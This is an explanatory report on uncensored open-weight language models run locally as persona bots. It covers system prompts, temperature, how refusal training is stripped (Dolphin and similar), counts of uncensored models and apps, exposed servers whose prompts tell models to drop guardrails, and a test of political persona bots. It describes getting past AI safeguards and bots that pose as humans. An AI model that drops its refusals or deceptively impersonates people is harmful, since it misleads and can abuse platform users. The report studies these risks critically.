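# Uncensored open-weight language models as persona bots, and the risk of misuse on social platforms

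## What a local persona bot is: open weights, system prompts and temperature

A persona bot is an automated account or chatbot whose language model plays a fixed, invented character, such as a pirate in a game, a voter in a simulated survey or an angry partisan who replies to strangers on X. Most people meet these characters through a company's service, where the company can monitor what its model writes and cut off customers who misuse it. A local persona bot runs on hardware its operator owns or rents, with no model provider in between. Free software has let people run language models this way since 2023.

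A local persona bot consists of a model, a program that runs it, a system prompt and a few settings. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights. The system prompt is a standing instruction that describes the character. The settings control how the program chooses words, and the best known is the sampling temperature. Some operators also replace the ordinary model with an "uncensored" one, which rarely refuses a request. How much harm such a bot could do on a social platform depends on each of these parts.

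### Predicting the next word

A language model reads some text and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary on how well it would come next. The program turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The scores depend on the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections in its neural network. Developers set these weights in a first stage called pre-training, by running the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjusting the connections whenever it predicts badly (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

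A model that has only been pre-trained can only continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same pre-trained model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

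That further training gives the model a default character, the polite and helpful assistant. Models can slip out of this character, as they can with any other. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of several models during simulated conversations in which they weren't told to play a character, and found that talk of therapy and philosophy moved them furthest from the assistant.

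### Running a model at home

A hosted model stays on a company's servers, and users send it text and get text back through a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file of weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. People often call these models "open source". Developers seldom release the training data and code, which a persona bot doesn't need, so Bengio and colleagues consider the term inaccurate in most cases.

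In early 2023, Meta's own code for running its LLaMA models was written for computers with an expensive NVIDIA graphics card. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes how the programmer Georgi Gerganov got round this in March of that year with llama.cpp, a free program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary processor and ordinary memory. An ordinary processor was fast enough because, to produce each word, the computer has to move billions of weights from memory to the processor, which often takes longer than the calculations. Smaller weights therefore make the model run faster, as well as letting it fit into less memory.

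Programmers shrink the weights by quantization, which stores each one less precisely, in fewer bits (for example, 4 instead of 16). *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of code completion for a little-used programming language, reports that quantization shrank a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) from 14.19 to 4.36 gibibytes with no major loss in performance. On a computer whose memory delivers 50 gigabytes a second, reading the full-size file once per word would limit the output to about three words a second. The compressed file raises the limit to ten or eleven, which is faster than most people read.

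The same arithmetic limits the size of model a home computer can run. At 6 bits per weight, a model of 30 billion parameters takes up about 23 gigabytes, and NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32. *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (2025), a test of whether small businesses could run their own models, reports that models of this class fit comfortably in that card's memory. A model of 70 billion parameters needs 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits. According to *Silicon Showdown* (2026), owners of gaming cards must then either compress the model so much that its answers get worse or move part of it onto the main processor, which makes it run much more slowly. So home use mostly means models of roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters. The smallest of these can run without compression. In the code-completion study, an uncompressed model of 3 billion parameters ran faster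 than the compressed one of 7 billion.

Models of this size are well behind the best. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimated from data up to August 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI later estimated that the largest open-weight models, most of which need more than a home computer, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. These lags probably matter little for persona bots, because a two-sentence reply to a stranger's post takes far less ability than the graduate-level science questions on which such rankings are partly based.

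### The system prompt

The bot's character comes from the system prompt, an instruction placed before every exchange. If the prompt describes a grumpy librarian who resents interruptions, a bot asked for the capital of Australia might complain about being interrupted before answering "Canberra". Without the system prompt, the same weights produce a polite "Canberra" and perhaps an offer of further help.

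The program that runs the chat turns the conversation into one long text. In Lambert's example of a friendly pirate, the system prompt comes first and the user's message follows, with special markers separating the two and a last marker opening the assistant's turn. The model continues the text from there. When the user asks a second question, the program rebuilds the text with the system prompt, the first question, the first answer and the second question. The weights store nothing about the conversation. The librarian persists because its description is at the top of the text every time.

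A system prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its weights. The model computes the probability of the next word from all the text so far. The weights determine how it does this, and the prompt is part of the text. After a description of a grumpy librarian, complaints become more likely because the training data contained many examples of grumpy people and librarians. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account, describing persona prompting as invoking a concept that the model already has from pre-training. A short prompt therefore works best for familiar types, and the prompt for an obscure character has to supply the details itself.

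Developers also train models to give the system prompt priority. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes the convention that the system prompt's instructions apply throughout the context window (all the text the model can take in at once) and override anything in later messages that conflicts with them. Nothing in the model's arithmetic enforces this priority, and users sometimes persuade a model to ignore it. Because the prompt is ordinary text in the model's input, parts of it can also appear in the output. When this happens in a public post, it is called a prompt leak, and it shows outsiders the hidden instructions or the model behind the account.

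A persona can fail if the prompt describing it is not sent again on every turn. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a personal agent named Paul, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, that one day began to treat Paul as somebody else. The software was sending Paul's description only at the start of each session, so later turns included the whole conversation but not the description. Fraile Navarro then tested the effect deliberately, with some automated status checks before each test message. Nothing went wrong in the 20 sessions where the description was sent on every turn, but 37 of the 40 sessions where it was sent only once went wrong in some way, typically because the agent spoke of Paul in the third person or failed to recognise that a user was addressing it. Putting the description back repaired 10 sessions out of 10.

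The result needs two qualifications. When a lively exchange between Paul and a human replaced the status checks, the model stayed in character without the description in all 20 sessions, so the conversation itself can sustain a persona for a while. The software also had its own system prompt with a different identity, which the model could fall back on. The experiment used a hosted model, but local programs build the text in the same way.

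Even when the system prompt is sent every time, it makes up a smaller and smaller share of the text as a conversation grows, and the model's replies tend to drift back towards its defaults. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within as few as eight rounds. This is a real weakness for a companion chatbot. It should matter much less for a bot on a social platform if the bot treats each post as a new exchange, because it then seldom reaches eight rounds.

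Fine-tuning is the other way to make a character. It continues the model's training on chosen examples, perhaps several thousand replies by grumpy librarians, and changes the weights or adds a small set of extra ones called an adapter. This requires data, computing time and access to the weights, whereas a system prompt can be written in a text editor. If somebody deletes the prompt, a prompted character is gone by the next message. Fine-tuning keeps the character without any prompt, in every copy of the fine-tuned model. Prompting is better for running many characters, since one unaltered model can play a hundred of them from a hundred short texts.

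### Temperature

The sampling temperature acts at the last step, when the program turns scores into probabilities. Write z_i for the score of word i and T for the temperature. The probability of drawing word i is then

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over all the candidate words. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) traces the device back to work from 1985, long before today's language models. Suppose that the librarian is about to open a reply and that only three words are in the running, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The formula gives these probabilities, rounded to whole numbers:

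| Candidate word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hush | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| Quiet | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| Hello | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values make the most likely word even more likely, and at 0 the program always picks it. Higher values make the probabilities more even, and at extreme temperatures all words become equally likely, which produces gibberish. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) describes the setting as a trade-off between reliability and diversity.

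Temperature changes how varied the output is, but never the order in which the words rank. The ratio of two words' probabilities is exp((z_i − z_k)/T), which is above 1 whenever word i has the higher score, whatever the temperature. A one-point lead in score makes a word 7.4 times as likely as its rival at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.6 times at T = 2. For "Hello" to become the librarian's most likely opening, the scores themselves would have to change, and that takes different weights or a different prompt, which is where the bot's viewpoint is set.

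The variety adds up quickly over a whole reply. If the choice in the table were repeated for each of 20 words, the program would pick the top word every time in about one reply out of 17 at T = 0.5, and in about one out of 3,500 at T = 1.

The rule about order holds only for one word at a time, with the text before it fixed. Once the program has drawn an unlikely word, the rest of the reply builds on it, so a librarian persona at high temperature will occasionally say hello and carry on pleasantly. A high temperature can dilute a persona or bring out opinions that the model would otherwise seldom express, but it cannot be used to choose which side the bot takes. Experiments are needed to measure how large these effects are with real political prompts.

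### Refusals and "uncensored" models

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. In the common method, which Lambert describes, people compare possible replies to the same message and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict which replies people will prefer, and the developer then adjusts the first model's weights to make those replies more likely. If people prefer the reply that declines to help with a bomb, the model becomes likely to decline such requests. The training fails in both directions. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from 2026, mentions harmful requests that get through and users who complain that models refuse innocent ones.

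On a hosted model, refusal training is only one of several safeguards. The company can also filter inputs and outputs, keep logs, suspend accounts and correct a fault for all users at once. A downloaded model comes with none of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards such as content filters as trivial to disable on open-weight models, which leaves only what the developer trained into the weights. Anyone who has the weights can alter them too. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that somebody has deliberately altered after release so that it rarely refuses. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method when NPR's reporters looked. A site can take such models down, which Bengio and colleagues expect to stop many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies people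 have already saved.

Making a model "uncensored" removes its refusals, but adds no knowledge and does not in itself give the model a new character. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR about altered models that responded to talk of building a bomb in a "bubbly" tone, treating it as a great idea. They still behaved like helpful assistants but had lost the ability to refuse. A librarian persona would likewise behave much the same on an uncensored model until someone asked for something the ordinary model declines.

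Many objectionable bots would hardly need an uncensored model. For example, a short post supporting a tax cut, written in the voice of an invented nurse, contains little that refusal training is meant to catch. Uncensoring a model matters most when the text itself is abusive or dangerous.

People have respectable reasons to want such models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, named cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter suggested that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who writes software for removing refusals, argues more broadly that a handful of companies now decide what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". His objection has some force, but it does not help anyone find out how people use the altered models. Michigan Public reports that developers cannot monitor models that run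 on other people's computers, so much of what is known about their use is anecdotal.

### Harmless and harmful personas

Most personas are harmless. Novelists try out dialogue on them, game studios use them for shopkeepers and villains, and social scientists use them as stand-ins for survey respondents. A game villain can be vicious or dishonest without harming anybody, because the player knows it is fictional. Williams and colleagues had a small open-weight model answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as different personas, such as a German, a conservative or an old person. They found that the patterns connecting one answer to another did not resemble those in real people's answers.

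Misuse on social platforms takes three forms, which call for different remedies. One is the abusive persona, which insults, threatens or harasses people. The harm is in what the bot writes, so refusal training and content filters at least target the harmful text, and using an uncensored model makes more difference here than in the other two forms.

A partisan persona argues for one party or cause whatever the topic. People often do this legally, and a bot that openly campaigns for a party is not obviously worse than a leaflet. The concern is that one operator can run many such personas and make a fringe opinion look common.

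A deceptive persona misleads people about who is speaking. It may pose as a human, or claim to be a veteran, a nurse or a neighbour. Everything it posts about the world may be polite and even true, so a filter that checks the wording will pass it. Catching the lie requires knowing that the claimed identity is false, and the platform is usually better placed to find that out than the model's maker. The same account can also be partisan and abusive.

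## Dolphin and the supply of uncensored models

People who want an uncensored model seldom have to make one, because thousands are free to download. The Dolphin family, which former Microsoft engineer Eric Hartford began in 2023, appears most often in published software. Hartford has publicly explained his reasons several times, and the dispute over them covers many of the arguments for and against such models.

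### Hartford's case

In early 2023, developers could make a chatbot cheaply by training an open-weight model to imitate answers collected from ChatGPT. These models also learned ChatGPT's refusals, and Hartford thought they inherited a "liberal and progressive political bias" as well. In his essay *Uncensored Models*, published that May, he argued that models without the refusals should exist. He had by then trained several versions of one imitation model, WizardLM, without them.

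"Democrats deserve their model," he wrote, and so do Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other interest group. He saw no single correct set of values for a chatbot and no reason to let OpenAI choose one for everybody. He also argued that refusals block legitimate uses. A novelist may need characters who torture and murder, erotic role-play is legal, and wondering how a bomb works is different from building one. His third argument was about ownership. His toaster toasts when he wants, so a model on his own computer should answer his questions instead of arguing. Finally, he argued that anyone who wants to train their own rules into a model needs to start with one that doesn't already have someone else's rules.

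Hartford thought some refusals were reasonable. The essay calls OpenAI's approach "pretty good" for general purposes and accepts that public chatbots should resist questions about bombs and methamphetamine. "I do not oppose alignment," he told 404 Media later in 2023 for its article *Andreessen Horowitz Funds 'Uncensored' AI*. Alignment here means training a model to follow particular values. He wanted whoever runs a service to choose those values, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each have a suitable AI.

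Dolphin was Hartford's attempt to supply training data for uncensored models. Microsoft researchers had described a model called Orca, which learned from GPT-4's explanations. In his announcement of 2 July 2023, *Dolphin*, Hartford said he had doubted that Microsoft would release Orca's training data, so he and a group of volunteers built their own version. It contained about 1 million answers from GPT-4 and 3.5 million from the older GPT-3.5. The group then removed refusals, evasions and anything it considered biased. Users were supposed to add their own values to models trained on the data.

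This last step is harder than it sounds. A reader who commented on Hartford's essay accepted that refusals are fairly easy to spot, but asked how to identify biased answers automatically, and whether removing them would just push the model in another direction. The objection applies to Dolphin, which learned from OpenAI's answers minus the ones Hartford's group disliked, so there is no good reason to assume it is politically neutral.

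Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, paid for Dolphin's computing with a grant, and Hartford told 404 Media that the firm had no control over the work. When the French company Mistral released its Mixtral model in December 2023, Hartford released a Dolphin version within about a week, according to DailyAI's *Dolphin Mixtral* (2023). Later versions use other companies' models, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which fits easily on a home computer. The download page for that Dolphin version, Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, showed 92,782 downloads in a month.

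That page, from a group Hartford founded, is aimed mainly at businesses. The group complains that the companies behind hosted models change or withdraw them without warning, control the system prompt, impose the same values on every customer and can read every query. These complaints are fair, but most of them apply equally well as arguments for any local model. A business that ran an unaltered Llama on its own computers would keep its data private and could use the same version for as long as it liked. It would need an uncensored model only if refusals got in its way.

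### The lighter and the chainsaw

In October 2024, NBC News asked Hartford about a network of X accounts that had used Dolphin to write political replies. (A Russian network called CopyCop probably used Dolphin too.) According to Raw Story's *'For good and for evil'*, Hartford compared Dolphin to a lighter or a chainsaw, called it "a tool that can be used for good and for evil", and said that deceptive political messaging was an inevitable result of the technology. His 2023 essay had similarly ended by telling users that they were as responsible for a model's output as for what they did with a knife or a car.

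Philipp Emanuel Weidmann was the only developer of uncensoring software NPR interviewed for its May 2026 story. He also called AI models tools, and saw their use by criminals as a consequence of that. If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he told Michigan Public, they will "lock in power structure forever". He is preparing to keep his software available even if the major sharing sites take the altered models down. Weidmann has a point that a company can remove the refusals from its own models whenever it likes, but a small uncensored model on a home computer does little to close the gap in power between its owner and that company.

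Two days after his essay, Hartford published *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models* on his blog, a reply he had asked GPT-4 to write because he found his human opponents shrill. One of the main objections in it is that "every interest group" includes hate groups and extremists. Another is that a toaster cannot spread misinformation, incite violence or harass people, so rules that suit toasters may not suit AI. Hartford then had GPT-4 answer these objections, and it replied that society lets people drive and punishes those who drive dangerously, and could treat AI the same way. Hartford found some validity on both sides but judged his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

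His comparison with driving is weak because making users responsible deters them only if somebody can trace them. Drivers need licences and cars carry number plates, so the police can usually find out who was driving. A persona bot's operator may be anonymous, and people who take the bot for a real person don't know that there is an operator to look for.

The argument from ownership has a similar gap. It is convincing for the novelist, who asks for a murder scene and is the only one to read the result. But when a bot replies to strangers on X, the strangers don't own the computer and didn't choose the model. Hartford's wish to leave a model's values to whoever runs the service also fails for abusive bots, because the person running one wants it to be abusive. Hartford warned on the download page for an older version, *Dolphin 2.2 70b*, that the model would go along with unethical requests,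 and advised people to add their own safeguards before offering it as a service. A troll would ignore that advice, though a responsible company would follow it.

In comments to Reuters carried by the insurance trade site Carrier Management, Rachel Adams, head of the Global Center on AI Governance, said that labs are not responsible for every later misuse of the open-weight models they publish. She said they still have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms, document the risks and provide tools that reduce them. It would be odd to hold the original developer to this standard but exempt the person who deliberately removes the safeguards.

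### Which safeguards are missing

Any local model lacks the provider's controls described earlier, and an uncensored one has also lost most of its refusals. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 report from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, also counts rate limits among the provider's controls.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Ordinary local model | Uncensored local model |
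|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes, in the weights | Mostly removed |
| Input and output filters | The provider can run them | Only if the operator adds them | Only if the operator adds them |
| Logging | The provider can keep and search records | Only on the operator's own machine | Only on the operator's own machine |
| Rate limits | The provider sets them | None, apart from the speed of the hardware | None, apart from the speed of the hardware |
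| Account bans | The provider can close the account | No account to close | No account to close |

Hardware speed is not much of a limit. At ten words a second, a home computer could write more than 20,000 forty-word replies a day, not counting the time it needs to read the posts it is answering. That is far more than any ordinary social media account posts. An operator who switches from a hosted model to a local one is no longer subject to the model provider's control, but the platform can still cap how often the account posts or suspend it.

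A hosted model can also be uncensored. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, describes a version of Dolphin that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to many models, commissioned it from Hartford. Venice could cut off its customers, but the weights are also public, and it can't stop people who download them from using the model.

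### How much uncensored models will do

Uploaders choose the label "uncensored" themselves, and it doesn't guarantee much. 404 Media's reporter ran a small early Dolphin model on his own computer and asked it about suicide. The model first gave a warning and a hotline number, and supplied methods only when he insisted. Asked whether some races are less intelligent than others, it rejected the claim, while Hartford's uncensored WizardLM replied that there was "some evidence" for it.

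Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested this more systematically by sending the same unsafe requests to 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones. The requests, which an AI model drafted and Sokhansanj edited, covered election disinformation, illegal instructions, harassment and several other kinds of harm. He sent each request with no prior conversation, at a sampling temperature of 0.7. A second AI model graded the answers on a scale from refusal to full compliance, and Sokhansanj checked its grading by hand.

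The altered models complied with 74.1% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 18.8%. These figures count vague or partial answers as compliance. If only full answers count, the averages in his results are about 64% and 16%, so stricter grading changes the gap only a little.

Compliance varied widely among the altered models. The most compliant went along with 96% of requests and the least compliant with 35%, which was lower than the 41% for one unaltered model, a version of Qwen that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further. Comparing two versions of the same model shows the effect of alteration more clearly. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters went from 12% to 82% after it was altered, and its 14-billion-parameter sibling went from 4% to 67%. The DeepSeek version rose only from 41% to 59%. Size made little difference among the altered models, so an operator gains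 little compliance by using one too big for a home computer.

Sokhansanj picked mostly large and recent models, with at most a few from each family, so 74.1% is not an estimate for uncensored models in general. He also did not give the models a character to play. An unaltered model might comply with more than 18.8% of such requests if its system prompt described a villain.

Refusal training is also easy to undo in the strongest current models. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a 2026 collaboration with the non-profit FAR.AI, tested 21 leading open-weight models and found that people could alter every one to get round its safeguards.

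A model that complies more is not necessarily more abusive. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) gave models 2,400 opening passages, many of them chosen to provoke hateful text, and had a classifier score the continuations. An uncensored version of Llama 2 produced toxic text 10% of the time, against 6.3% for Meta's own chat version. For Google's Gemma 2, the rates were almost the same, at 0.8% for the uncensored version and 0.6% for Google's own. When the researchers trained the same Gemma model on 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, its rate rose to 6%, a far larger increase than the deliberate attempt to remove refusals had produced.

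Two uncensored models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits what Sokhansanj found. His altered models were much more likely to help with fraud or disinformation, but their compliance rose least on requests for biased or stereotyped content. An operator who wants a hateful character will probably still have to ask for one in the system prompt or train the model on hateful text.

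### Why deleting a model changes little

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates. This left 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. The copies are mostly compressed versions that run on home computers. These figures count uploads, so the same weights can appear several times.

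Different people publish the original models and make the copies. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of all copies. The busiest account, which made 36%, takes requests from the public and has automated part of the work. Another converts models of every kind in bulk, and only 6% of its output is uncensored models.

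A copy is a complete model and works without the original. When Hartford released Dolphin 2.2, for instance, an account called TheBloke published a compressed version (TheBloke, in *Dolphin 2.2 70B*). If Hartford had then deleted his upload, people could still have downloaded TheBloke's, and even if Hugging Face had removed both, any copies on other sites would have remained. This happened on a larger scale when one of the three big copying accounts, with 936 uncensored models, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs reports that copies of those models are still in circulation.

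*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found that a third of the models it identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other sites. According to the study, Hugging Face does not look for such models itself and acts only when users report them.

Deletion can sometimes work. The average of 2.4 copies per original is raised considerably by one popular producer, whose 192 originals account for about 1,800 copies. The other originals average fewer than two copies each, and some presumably have none. A site that deleted an uncopied model soon after its release might well get rid of it, although few people would probably use a model that nobody has copied.

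10a Labs sees the copying accounts as the bottleneck in the supply. Removing three of them would take down half the copies on Hugging Face. The effect might not last, since others could easily take over this automated work, and banning the account that converts models in bulk would also remove more than 20,000 ordinary models.

The studies disagree about how many uncensored models there are, mainly because they define them differently. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 by tracing the models and training data each one came from. They checked 84 at random and confirmed that all could produce harmful content. But their definition includes any model without safeguards, even unaltered ones such as Mistral 7B, a pre-trained model with over 19 million downloads that never had refusal training. Sokhansanj found 8,608 uploads by searching for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay", and the latter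 must have returned some models that still refuse.

Uncensored models appear to be a small part of what people download. In Sokhansanj's figures, the 8,608 uploads had about 43 million downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5 7B. Downloads are a poor measure of users, though, because one person may download the same model many times and another may run a single copy for a year.

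### What people build with them

10a Labs also looked on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, and identified 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Dolphin models account for 499 of them, or 30%. Dolphin leads largely because developers can easily add it from the standard catalogue of Ollama, a popular free program for running local models.

Convenience also seems to matter more than the number of models available. Late in 2025, new software automated the removal of refusals, and the output of original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. But the growth in applications had begun earlier, in mid-2025, as Ollama matured. GitHub gained about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Another thousand uncensored models may therefore change little if the existing ones already do what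 people want.

General chatbots are the largest group of applications, at 37%. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each, and the remainder includes sexual role-play and coding tools. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It called the rest ambiguous. That label covers anything with both legitimate and harmful uses, so an "ambiguous" application may be entirely innocent.

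Many of the malicious tools are ordinary programs built around a standard uncensored model. Their makers specialised them through the system prompt, connected tools and user interface, without altering the model further.

The figures have serious weaknesses. GPT-5 did the sorting in a single pass, no human checked the results against a known standard, and 10a Labs did not measure the error rate. If GPT-5 wrongly labeled hacking tools as malicious when they were meant for security professionals testing their own systems, then 25% is too high. The search also covered only public code, and people who run covert bot networks have little reason to publish theirs.

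The biggest gap for social platforms is that 10a Labs had no category for social-media bots. It found 110 applications that mention the messaging service Telegram, typically chatbots that people choose to talk to. A program that posts on X as a made-up voter could be among the general chatbots or the unlisted remainder, or might not be on GitHub at all. So the 25% figure doesn't measure how many people use uncensored models for personas that deceive or harass others.

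NPR's reporters found only scattered examples of people using altered models, and none involved a persona bot on a social platform. Several people on X said they had made pornography with the models, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with one, and a crime forum user recommended uncensoring software to someone who wanted to make scam calls.

### Servers open to the internet

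The scan behind the SentinelLABS report gives a rare view of local models in use. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but some owners open it to the internet, deliberately or by mistake. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps the internet, found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, and about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

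Some of these servers also revealed their system prompts. On at least 201 hosts, the researchers found standard prompts that tell the model to drop its guardrails. That is about one host in 870, but the true number is probably higher because they could read only some of the prompts. Such a prompt does not necessarily make an ordinary model uncensored, since the model may still refuse. The count does not show how often the instruction worked.

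A Reuters report in Carrier Management gave a figure that sounds much larger. The researchers could see the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity. That is about 2% of all the models observed, but the prompts of the other three quarters are unknown. This figure can't be compared directly with the 201, because it is a share of models rather than a number of hosts, and "could enable harmful activity" covers far more than an instruction to drop guardrails. It would also be wrong to apply the 7.5% to all 175,108 hosts, which would give about 13,000.

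The open servers are also a problem because strangers can use them. SentinelLABS warns that spammers and propagandists could generate text on them while the owners pay for the electricity. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who directs its research, told Reuters that some of the current use was "obviously criminal", but the published results cover only how the servers are set up and don't show what people have written with them. The scan also covers only machines that accept outside connections, so it would miss a persona bot whose model runs on a closed home computer.

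## Tests of political persona prompts and temperature in local models

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested how well models on a home computer play political partisans, which counts of downloads and exposed servers cannot show. Lukasz Olejnik, of the Department of War Studies at King's College London, had four local models argue with Reddit posts in the voices of eight invented people, and a language model graded the results. The experiment used a single temperature, but other researchers have measured how temperature affects refusals and simulated opinions.

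### Olejnik's experiment

The posts came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, others argue with it, and the original poster can mark the comment that answered it best. Olejnik took 180 threads, each with a short opening post and a comment marked as best.

Each persona was a short list of traits covering political position, communication style, tone and attitude to the post, plus an age and a gender. Two personas were far left, two far right, two moderate, one left and one right. Some were deliberately hard to play. The right-wing persona, for example, had to be both empathetic and sarcastic. The models had instructions to write about 300 characters, roughly the length of a post on X, and not to mention being an AI.

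The models were Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, Google's Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B and Gemini Nano, a small Google model built into Chrome. None was an uncensored version. All ran on consumer hardware at a temperature of 0.8.

Each model wrote two replies to every thread as each persona. For the direct reply, the model was given only the opening post from the thread. For the rebuttal, it was also given the winning comment and had to answer it. Eight personas, 180 threads, four models and two kinds of reply gave 11,520 outputs.

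Another copy of Qwen3 30B graded them all. Olejnik's main measure, persona fidelity, is how well a reply matches the character that the prompt describes. The judge rated style, tone and political stance separately from 1 to 5, and the score is their average:

fidelity = (style + tone + stance) / 3

The measure of extreme content covers only the far-left and far-right personas. A reply counted as extreme if the judge rated its rhetoric at the top end of a five-point intensity scale and also found cues typical of the ideology, such as nationalist themes for the far right or anti-capitalist language for the far left. A reply could therefore count as extreme without being hateful, threatening or false.

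### High fidelity, and more extreme replies in arguments

Fidelity was typically 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5. The table gives each model's average fidelity and the share of its far-left and far-right replies that the judge classed as extreme.

| Model | Fidelity, direct replies | Fidelity, rebuttals | Extreme, direct replies | Extreme, rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.39 | 4.34 | 63.5% | 85.4% |
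| Gemini Nano | 4.20 | 4.21 | 49.4% | 76.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.13 | 4.14 | 43.3% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.07 | 4.05 | 42.4% | 69.2% |

A score of 4.2 is hard to interpret because the judge did not grade replies written without a persona or comments by real partisans for comparison.

Extreme content rose by 22 to 29 points in every model when the persona replied to an opposing comment. The prompt had already told the models to be far left or far right, and the comment gave them something to attack, so the rise doesn't mean that arguing radicalised them. Tone also had a large effect. In rebuttals, the aggressive, sarcastic far-right persona produced extreme replies 94% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, while the empathetic, analytical persona with the same political position did so 37% to 67% of the time.

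Some of the rise may come from the judge. When it graded a rebuttal for ideology, it could also see the comment that the persona was answering, and a partisan reply may look more partisan next to an opposing view. Reply length also changed, with 20% to 59% of rebuttals coming close to the requested 300 characters, compared with 3% to 25% of direct replies. Olejnik did not separate these effects, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

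The judge graded each reply for fidelity twice, first with only the persona and the reply, then with the thread as well. The average fell by 0.12 points for direct replies and hardly changed for rebuttals. But in rebuttals, the encouraging, empathetic moderate gained almost half a point, and the empathetic but sarcastic conservative lost about as much. Olejnik takes the losses as a sign that some personas are brittle, but the text was identical both times, so the change was in the judge's assessment.

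Olejnik also concludes that personas at the political extremes are more consistent than moderate ones, and warns that the most polarised views may be the easiest to automate. The evidence for this is weak because it rests largely on a score for ideological adherence that is lower for personas who speak mildly, as moderates do. The score gives a weight of 0.6 to matching the stance, 0.3 to rhetorical intensity and 0.1 to the presence of typical cues. A moderate who matches the stance perfectly with an intensity of 2 gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 = 3.7, while an extremist who matches perfectly with an intensity of 5 gets 4.6.

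Even so, the ordinary left-wing persona had the highest average (4.11), followed by the far left (3.96), the far right (3.74), the moderates (3.49) and the right-wing persona (3.38). The right-wing persona was the one with the confusing brief, so its low score is weak evidence about conservatism.

### How much the choice of model mattered

Olejnik describes the results as "persona-over-model". The best and worst models differed by only about 0.3 points in fidelity, and the differences were not statistically significant.

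The significance test could easily have missed a modest difference between models, because it compared eight averages per model, one per persona, and the personas varied widely. Gemma's direct replies were extreme 63.5% of the time and Qwen's 42.4%, which is a sizable gap. All four models could play a partisan, but swapping one model for another would make the persona noticeably milder or harsher.

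### No refusals

The judge found no refusals among the 11,520 replies, counting as a refusal any reply that declined the task, offered only standard safety warnings or changed the subject. A rule of thumb for events that never occur (three divided by the number of trials) puts the true refusal rate below 0.026%. That limit applies only to these eight personas and these threads, and a persona that made threats or used slurs might well have drawn refusals.

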